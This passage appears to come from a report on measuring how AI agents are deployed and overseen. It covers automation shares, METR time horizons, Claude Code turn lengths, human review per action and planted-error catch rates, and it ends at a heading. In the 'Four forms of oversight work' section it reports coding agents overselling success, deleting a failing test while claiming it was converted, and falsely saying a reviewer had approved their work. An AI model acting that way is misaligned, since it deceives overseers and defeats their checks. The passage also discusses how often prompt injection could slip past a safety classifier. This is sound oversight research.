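OpenAI's Codex figures classify delegation by task size, counting the users who have delegated long tasks. A one-line translation would barely count on that measure, but the Index treats it as a full case of automation. The Codex figures don't distinguish users who review every step from users who review none, and both systems rely on a model's judgement instead of observing the person. Neither shows how often people approve or interrupt an agent's actions, or how long the agent works between their inputs.

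### How a changing mix moves the share

The automation share is a weighted average. If w is a group's share of all conversations and a is the share of that group's conversations that are automated, then:

Automation share = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The total delegated share can change because people in some group delegate more, which changes a, or because one group grows faster than another, which changes w. In this invented example, an agent product gains new customers and nobody changes how they work.

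| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 900 | 900 |
| Automated, at 40% | 360 | 360 |
| Agent sessions | 100 | 900 |
| Automated, at 80% | 80 | 720 |
| Overall automation share | 44% | 60% |

The share rises by 16 points, all of it from w, so the rise does not show that users have become more trusting. It is still more than a statistical artefact, because the number of automated sessions has grown from 440 to 1,080, and more of them could go wrong unseen.

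A falling share can hide a rise in the number of automated conversations. Automation on Claude.ai went from 49% to 45% between August and November 2025. If total conversations grew by more than about 9% over that period, the number of automated ones still rose. Readers can't tell whether it did, because each sample contains a million conversations regardless of total traffic.

The directive share also depends on the mix of users. In February 2026, according to Business Data Solutions, 38.1% of newer users' conversations were directive, compared with 29.4% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. If newer users went from 40% to 60% of conversations, the directive share would rise from 32.9% to 34.6% without anyone changing their habits. That rise is larger than the one-point fall in automation between November and February. Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl advertisements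 brought in many first-time users during the week it sampled. Their arrival would have pushed the directive share up, so automation may have fallen more among established users than it did overall, or other changes in the mix may have cancelled out the effect.

The usual remedy is to hold the weights fixed, so that the comparison covers the same mix of tasks. Appel and colleagues did a version of this for August 2025 and found that directive use had risen across a wide range of occupational categories, so a shift towards different tasks couldn't explain the whole increase. This check doesn't rule out a change in who was doing those tasks, and it can't account for work that has left the sample. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, and neither sample includes customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

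### Who could game it, and what it is good for

Anthropic produces the figures and chooses the model that labels the conversations, and changing that model has moved the result by four points. Business Data Solutions points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude complements workers, though it also credits the company with acknowledging limitations in its reports. Outsiders can't rerun the labelling because they don't have the conversations.

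If a regulator attached obligations to a high automation share, a developer could lower its share by making an agent ask unnecessary questions. A user who clicked "continue" each time without reading might then be counted as collaborating. API customers could get a similar effect by splitting one instruction into several exchanges.

Even so, few deployment indicators have a comparable public record. Anthropic applied the same five modes to five samples over 13 months and disclosed most of the changes that make the samples hard to compare. It says the full datasets are free to use, and their breakdowns by task let other researchers separate some effects of a changing task mix from changes in behaviour. Some evidence also suggests that the share reflects real reliance on AI. When Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions, those with higher automation shares said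 that AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by delegating, or delegated because they already believed it.

The breakdown by task is more useful for tracking risk than the headline share. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic found that a group of API tasks it calls automated trading and market operations had at least doubled its share of traffic. The tasks included monitoring markets and proposing specific investments. Neither of these involves placing a trade, and the figure doesn't measure how much money was involved. But this consequential use was growing quickly while the automation share on Claude.ai moved by one percentage point.

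## How long deployed agents work on their own

The automation share records whether someone handed over a task, but not how long the agent worked alone. People describe that using three quantities, which they often confuse. Task length is how long the job would take a skilled person, running time is how long the agent takes, and step count is how many actions the agent takes before a person intervenes. The figures for the three example jobs are invented.

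| Job | Task length | Running time | Steps before a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault in a large program | 5 hours | 40 minutes | 120 |
| Wait for a test run and report the result | 5 minutes | 3 hours | 3 |
| Delete a company's only backup | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 1 |

The deletion has the lowest figure in every column, and it is the job most likely to cause serious harm.

Fortune (2026) mixed up two of these quantities when it wrote that some OpenAI tasks "took agents between four and eight hours". OpenAI had estimated how long the tasks would take a person. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* makes the same mistake with figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, by treating METR's measure of task length as a forecast of how many hours agents will be able to run.

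### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time in tests. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. A model with tools then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form:

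P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the task length, P is the model's chance of success, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is five hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 1.25 hours and 20% of tasks that take a person 20 hours.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

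A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they need fewer actions. Repetition doesn't count towards task length, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent can therefore sort email for eight hours overnight with only a very short horizon.

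*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

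Long tasks are the main difficulty because timing people on them is expensive. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks.

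The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

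METR's main tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

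### What Anthropic measured in Claude Code

The best-known figures on running time come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code and API usage records. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could link its requests and follow whole sessions. API requests came unlinked, as in the Economic Index, so the researchers could analyse only single tool calls, each with the instructions and history sent with it. Sampling single calls also gives more weight to busy agents, because an agent that makes 200 calls is a hundred times as likely to appear as one that makes two.

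Only the Claude Code data could therefore show durations. The study measured turn duration, which is how long an agent works after a human input until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

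It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the wider mix of users changed the distribution. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reads the same chart as showing a rebound after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

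Growth in users could produce such a decline without anyone changing their habits. Suppose Claude Code handles a million turns a day and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add a million short turns, the same 1,000 long turns make up 0.05% of the total, and the 99.9th percentile falls. A count of turns longer than some fixed duration, such as 45 minutes, would be more useful for tracking risk because it would stay at 1,000.

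The durations cover only interactive sessions, which leaves out agents that start on a schedule.

### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One reason was that the longest turns had lengthened smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if improved capability were the only cause. The other was that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

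The staff figures are weak evidence of a gap between what the agent can do and how staff use it. Anthropic released more capable models during those months, so staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. That would mean staff's use of the agent was keeping up with its ability.

The smooth rise is better evidence, but the chart shows a seven-day average and users don't all switch to a new model at once, so a jump could easily look gradual. Jellyfish Research, which analyses data from companies' coding tools, separated its figures by model. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 briefly exceeded 150 minutes after early users adopted it, then settled near 90, within the 70-to-100-minute range it had found for Opus 4.6. Users may have tried longer tasks on the new model and then gone back to their old habits, which fits Anthropic's view that ability isn't the only limit.

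Anthropic also compared its longest turns with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and it comes from a test with no interruptions or real consequences. The Claude Code figure is elapsed time, which depends on the model's speed, the user's computer, and how often the user or the model stops the work. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures are compatible with no overhang in the longest turns.

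Users also have reason to delegate tasks shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, since the agent fails half the tasks of that length. Someone who needs an agent to be right nine times out of ten will delegate much shorter tasks.

### OpenAI's record of real tasks

OpenAI has come closest to measuring a horizon on real work, in two 2026 reports on its own research staff. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

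Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. Its success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make agents look better than they are. For example, if 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded and another 50 with unclear outcomes had all failed, the reported rate would be 46% but the true rate would be 31%.

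A success rate of 46% implies that the 50% horizon for unaided research tasks at OpenAI is around two to four hours, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds METR-style estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios are uncertain. Naam derived the METR-style figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using measured horizons. Researchers may also give agents vague or impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that agents do less in practice partly because they are less capable at ordinary work than at test tasks, which would explain some of the apparent overhang.

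### Steps before a person steps in

The main evidence on step counts comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build agents. It collected 306 responses between July and October 2025, and its main analysis covers the 86 systems in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% ran fewer than five.

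Only 60 respondents answered that question, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Sampling error alone would be about 12 percentage points either way, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Their interviews with 20 teams explain the low counts. Sixteen teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance, mostly to keep the agent reliable and under control. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment. The limits on steps were deliberate, so teams would not necessarily raise them for a more capable model.

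Step counts are useful because a faster model or a long wait doesn't change them, but a step has no standard size. Some of the teams' systems had more than 20 preset subtasks, any of which might involve several tool calls. The survey's ten steps are therefore not equivalent to the ten or so actions that each prompt triggers in Claude Code. A run with few steps can still take a long time. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

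### Why turns can shorten while autonomy grows

A faster model makes turns shorter without making the agent less autonomous. Anthropic mentions a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely generating text would take 18 minutes.

Subagents, extra agents that the main agent starts to do parts of its work, have a similar effect. If a job has ten independent parts of six minutes each, one agent needs an hour and five agents need twelve minutes. The amount of unsupervised work is the same, but the user has much less time to notice a mistake.

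Total agent time includes work done in parallel. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using about 25 hours of agent work, or 3.1 eight-hour days, for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The number of researchers running four or more agents at once was also rising, so the total could have grown without any single agent working alone for longer.

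Turn duration includes idle time, so it can overstate how long an agent works. In Jellyfish Research's spring 2026 data on Claude Code, the median turn was one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. The method counts whole minutes and gives every turn at least one, so the median is the lowest possible value. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that took more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another was running a check every ten minutes and producing no output.

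The 94-minute figure therefore doesn't show that the longest turns had doubled since Anthropic's study, which covered different users and defined turns differently. But agents did more than wait during long turns. Turns above the 99.9th percentile produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as those below the 90th.

Scheduled agents don't fit the idea of a turn. A check that runs every ten minutes could count as 144 short turns a day or as one turn that lasts until somebody intervenes. Time since the last human input would be a better measure, although a long interval isn't necessarily dangerous. In Anthropic's API sample, Claude rated routine system health checks an average of 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk.

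Turn duration would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could shorten turns by having the agent ask unnecessary questions, which would lower the automation share too, or lengthen them by having the agent wait before it reports back. A legal limit on turn length would therefore achieve little.

### What a production task horizon would record

A production task horizon would apply METR's idea to the tasks people actually give agents. For each task, a company would need to record an estimate of how long it would take a person, the outcome, and the number of human inputs along the way. It could then work out the task length at which agents succeed half the time with no human input after the first instruction.

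The company would also need to publish how many tasks it recorded at each length, because success depends on what people delegate. If users learn to delegate only what agents do well, the horizon lengthens even though the agents are no better. The horizon may also shorten while the amount of unsupervised work grows, because users have become more ambitious.

Outcomes are probably the hardest part to record. METR (2025) gave real software problems to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The agent's solutions passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the subset that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use without changes. A useful record would therefore need a category for unclear results, and ideally a later check on whether someone had to repair the work. Such a record would be more informative about p, the chance that a consequential action goes wrong,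 than the other deployment indicators are, although most failed tasks harm nobody.

Companies that run a whole agent product, such as Anthropic with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex, are best placed to publish a production horizon, while a company that sees only separate API requests could not produce one. OpenAI already estimates the length of tasks that Codex users delegate, and it reports success and interventions for its own researchers. Publishing all three measures for the same group of ordinary users would supply most of the data needed for a production horizon. Jellyfish Research could attempt a version for its customers, since it can link many agent sessions to the code that a team later accepted.

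Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Outside evaluators can supply only part of what is missing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Success rates grouped by task length would presumably reveal less to competitors, since OpenAI has already published its own.

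## Human review time per agent action

Turn durations and step counts measure how long an agent works between human inputs, but not how closely anyone checks what it did. The oversight ratio measures this by dividing human review time by the number of agent actions in the same period. A person who spends 30 minutes checking 60 actions averages 30 seconds per action. In the formula for uncaught harm, the ratio is relevant to q, the share of failures that people catch.

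Review time is hard to record because software can log a click but not whether the person read anything first. Companies therefore tend to publish related measures from their logs.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of permission requests that people grant | A high rate can mean careless reviewers or harmless requests |
| Interruption rate | Share of turns in which a person stops the agent | People also stop agents for being slow |
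| Interventions per session | Times a person steps in during a session | The number falls if the agent needs less help |
| Share of actions with a person in the loop | Actions with some human input or approval | The person may notice nothing |
| Share of output read | Agents' text that people actually read | Reading a claim doesn't verify it |

### One supervisor and twenty agents

In this invented example, a supervisor has one hour, each agent takes 120 actions in that time, and 1% of actions are consequential. With twenty agents, the supervisor loses 12 minutes to switching between them.

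| | One agent | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 120 | 2,400 |
| Review time | 60 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Attention per action | 30 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Consequential actions | 1.2 | 24 |
| Attention per consequential action, if the supervisor checks only those | 50 minutes | 2 minutes |

At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Two minutes per action may be plenty, but only if something reliably picks out the 24 actions that matter. The oversight ratio is 1.2 seconds in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a supervisor skims every action or studies the right one per cent.

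Agents also differ in how much review they need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which an agent uses a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent also stated its confidence, and the researchers looked for the rule for accepting answers or sending them to a clinician that required the least human review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, however, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A regulator that set one minimum ratio for all agents would therefore require too much review of some and too little of others.

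### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its usage records has the most detailed public figures on approvals and interruptions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

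Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. The auto-approval data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

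The share of sessions on auto-approval probably understates the share of actions that nobody approves. If 40% of sessions run on auto-approval and each contains three times as many actions as other sessions, two thirds of all actions go ahead without approval.

The interruption rate overstates how often people catch mistakes. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

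Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Most of these stops had little to do with danger. In 35% of them Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

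The API sample of 998,481 tool calls covers a wider range of agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person in the loop, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Claude's mistakes tended to inflate the figures for human involvement, but Anthropic notes that the figures may also miss some human review, because a customer's staff may check an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't observe.

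The most important number for risk is how many irreversible calls had no human involvement, which can't be calculated from the separate percentages for irreversibility and human involvement. If human involvement were equally common across all calls, about 2,200 of the roughly 8,000 irreversible ones would have had none. The true number could be close to zero if customers reserve human checks for irreversible actions, or close to 8,000 if they don't.

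People may be less involved in the tasks where they are most needed. Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. But complex tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, since a one-line edit can take down a website and a compiler written in an isolated test environment can do little harm.

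### More output than staff can read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The count covers only interactive sessions that employees directed. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers added up the time of all subagents, counting both text generation and tool use but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated employee hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

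These choices affect the result. If staff actually worked 60 hours a week, the ratio would be four to one. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that it was 19 to one in Anthropic's research organisations, and that agents had already overtaken people in March if one also counts autonomous sessions. The six-to-one figure excludes those sessions, which probably get the least human attention.

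The study doesn't report an oversight ratio, but the hours it reports limit how high that ratio could be. Across the company, there were six agent hours for every employee hour, so employees who did nothing but supervise could spend at most ten minutes on each agent hour. In research, where the ratio was 19 to one, they could spend about three minutes. If agents took 120 actions an hour, as in the invented example, employees could spend at most five seconds on each action across the company and 1.6 seconds in research.

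Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week. Hochstein (2026) lists the weekly hours by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

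People don't need to read all of this output. Much of what would fill an engineer's 424 hours of reading is presumably code and progress notes, and running a program can be a better check than reading it. But code usually takes longer to understand than prose, and the estimate allows no time for comparing a contract summary with the contract. Reading time shows that people must choose what to review, but it doesn't measure how well they choose.

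Agents also make it hard for reviewers to choose what needs attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who call for help with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. Staff have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building monitoring tools, writing instructions for groups of agents, and having one agent review another. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. PyTorchKR's account of the method shows that the 22% came from an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It therefore doesn't measure hours of supervision, although Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes it as a share of employees' time.

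Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input. This figure does not show how long people spend reviewing, because an agent can wait while its user reads the work carefully, attends a meeting or sleeps. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that such a figure counts someone who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck.

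One result suggests that thinner review hasn't obviously made the work worse. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code at a similar rate to code that the agents' users wrote by hand in the same month and directory. This evidence is useful because it concerns outcomes, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, so a fall in attention could let errors through and also keep them out of these rates.

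The data come only from Anthropic, which sells agents, and outsiders can't check them because the company hasn't released the raw records. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of an expected stock market listing. Anthropic has a commercial incentive to show that its agents are productive, but the finding that staff can't keep up with them also makes human control look weak.

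### Four forms of oversight work

Usage records show when people click, but little about what they are trying to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at least weekly, most of them daily. They identified four forms of oversight work:

- A priori control means setting limits and instructions before giving the agent a task.
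- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent before it starts.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in where necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking the result afterwards.

The oversight ratio is a poor measure of work done in advance. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes making sure that an agent can't reach the live customer database, and the agent then takes 10,000 actions over a month. That comes to 0.12 seconds per action. Yet those 20 minutes may prevent more harm than hours spent reading the agent's output, because an agent without access to the database can't delete it. An analyst who counts only review time would leave out the 20 minutes altogether.

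Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Because agents' code is hard to review, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. The study had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so it can't show how common these habits are. It does show that some experienced users rely on shortcuts, and people with less experience may have little else to rely on.

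Agents sometimes make those shortcuts unreliable. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. A developer who checked only the summary and the remaining tests would have seen nothing wrong. Other agents falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved their work, so a record of approvals is reliable only if it comes from the reviewer.

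### Whether less review means less control

Some see a decline in human review per action as a loss of control. They argue that people can't stop an action they never notice, and that the number of actions is growing much faster than the number of people available to notice them. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and that METR knows of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of these agents.

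Anthropic argues in its February study that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. It advises against laws requiring approval of each step, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its main evidence that experienced users still pay attention is that they interrupt agents at a higher rate than less experienced users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but the soundness of its argument doesn't depend on its motives.

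The disagreement is largely about whether a person can notice a problem and act before the harm is permanent. An engineer can stop a two-hour rewrite of a program halfway through and discard the changes, but wouldn't have time to interrupt a command that deletes the only backup in five seconds. Being able to intervene is therefore a reasonable standard for slow or reversible work, while irreversible actions need a check before they run.

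Such checks need not overwhelm reviewers. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the twenty agents in the invented example would produce about 19 requests an hour (one every three minutes) instead of 2,400. Many of those would be ordinary emails, which a rule could exempt. But the checks work only if people read the requests.

### Approval fatigue and automated reviewers

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without considering them after seeing many harmless ones. Neely traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that as automation improves, its operators get less practice for the moments when they are needed.

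Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate in Claude Code at 93%, and Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article on a software vendor's blog, gives a more recent figure of 97%. These high rates don't prove that reviewers are fatigued, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

Catch rates are far more informative. *Unless* draws on Anthropic's announcement that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code, and on a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Refusing 3% of requests at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones, so the human reviewers did better than chance. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, so the human catch rate in ordinary use could be higher.

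Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the automated check, a classifier that, before each tool call runs, examines it for potentially destructive actions such as deleting large numbers of files. Users no longer have to approve every step. Previously, impatient developers could avoid this only by switching off permission checks altogether.

With automated review, a low oversight ratio no longer reliably indicates low safety. If a user switches from approving each command to relying on the classifier, human attention per action falls almost to zero, but the share of dangerous commands that get through also falls, from about 86% to 11%. The change of default also makes later auto-approval rates hard to compare with those in the February study, when users had to opt out of manual approval.

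Willison points out that an 11% miss rate is still a serious weakness. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, 20 attempts have a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an alert company might block the attacker after the first few, but the average catch rate for accidents is weak evidence of how well the classifier performs against someone searching for inputs it misses.

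Some developers have handed almost every approval step to AI. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour overnight run in which agents built 11 features for an iPhone app. For each feature, an agent wrote a plan and a managing agent approved it. Two models from different companies then reviewed the code, and the managing agent merged it into the app. A log of the run would contain many approvals and reviews, but none of the listed steps involved a person. Anyone who publishes an approval rate should therefore state who or what gave the approvals.

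Using AI reviewers from different companies is sensible, because two copies of one model may miss the same faults. Neely also recommends a second check by a different system, fewer approval requests, and a short list of actions that software never approves automatically.

### How companies could inflate the ratio

Most of these measures count reflexive clicks as oversight. If a regulator required a person in the loop for 90% of actions, a company could meet the target by showing staff a stream of prompts and letting them click "approve". Its figures would improve even though fatigue would make the staff worse at reviewing.

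Seconds per action are just as easy to manipulate. A company could disable the button for the first ten seconds of each prompt, or count all the time a review window is open as review time. It could also have agents bundle commands into scripts, so that 30 seconds spent reviewing a script of 100 commands counts as 30 seconds per action instead of 0.3.

Interruptions are harder to inflate by accident, but managers could inflate them deliberately by telling staff to stop each agent once a day. A low rate is no more trustworthy than a high one, since it can mean that agents are working well or that nobody is watching.

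### Planted errors and catch rates

A better approach is to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. The company would insert a known error into ordinary work, such as a request to delete a folder unrelated to the task, and record whether the reviewer stops it. Software would block the planted command even if the reviewer approved it. The share of planted errors that reviewers stop is the catch rate, which directly estimates q for errors of that kind.

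To reliably detect a fall in q from 90% to 80%, the test needs about 200 planted errors before the fall and 200 after. With one planted error per 1,000 actions, the supervisor of twenty agents would see 2.4 an hour, so each set of 200 would take about 83 hours of supervision.

Planting errors at that rate could change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In the earlier worked example, one action in 100,000 was both consequential and wrong, so planted errors would be a hundred times as common as real ones. Reviewers who expect several tests a day are likely to be more alert than those who see a real problem once a month. The planted errors would also have to vary, or staff would learn to recognise them. A measured catch rate is therefore likely to be somewhat higher than the catch rate for real errors, but a measured rate of 13.6% would still be a clear warning.

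Companies could check the result by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of actions that reviewers approved. The sample should consist mostly of irreversible or otherwise consequential actions, because real errors are too rare among the rest. For agents that run without step-by-step approval, the equivalent test is to plant a fault and compare how long a person takes to notice it with how long it would take to do permanent damage.

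A catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects every action catches every error. The catch rate would be most useful broken down by type of action and by the number of agents each person supervises. If reviewers caught 80% of errors when supervising two agents and 30% when supervising twenty, a company would know roughly where to limit the number of agents per reviewer, which it couldn't learn from an average across its staff.

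Few outsiders can run such tests today, because they need access to the approval system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publicly report three measures, one of which is the oversight of agents' actions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, and those evaluators could plant errors without warning the reviewers. However, the proposal concerns agents inside AI companies. When a bank or hospital builds its own agent on a model's API, the model's developer may not know whether anyone reviews the agent's work, so the bank or hospital would have to run the test or let an auditor do it.

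## The share of web traffic that comes from agents

Companies that carry and protect web traffic can count visits from agents without the AI companies' help, whereas token counts, turn durations and review times depend on records that AI companies and their customers keep. In the formula for uncaught harm, a count of agent visits helps estimate N, the number of actions, but only for actions on the web.

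A bot is a program that sends requests to websites automatically. Agents that browse the web are a minority of bots, but the best-known claim about agent traffic reflects confusion between the two.

### How a network company classifies a request

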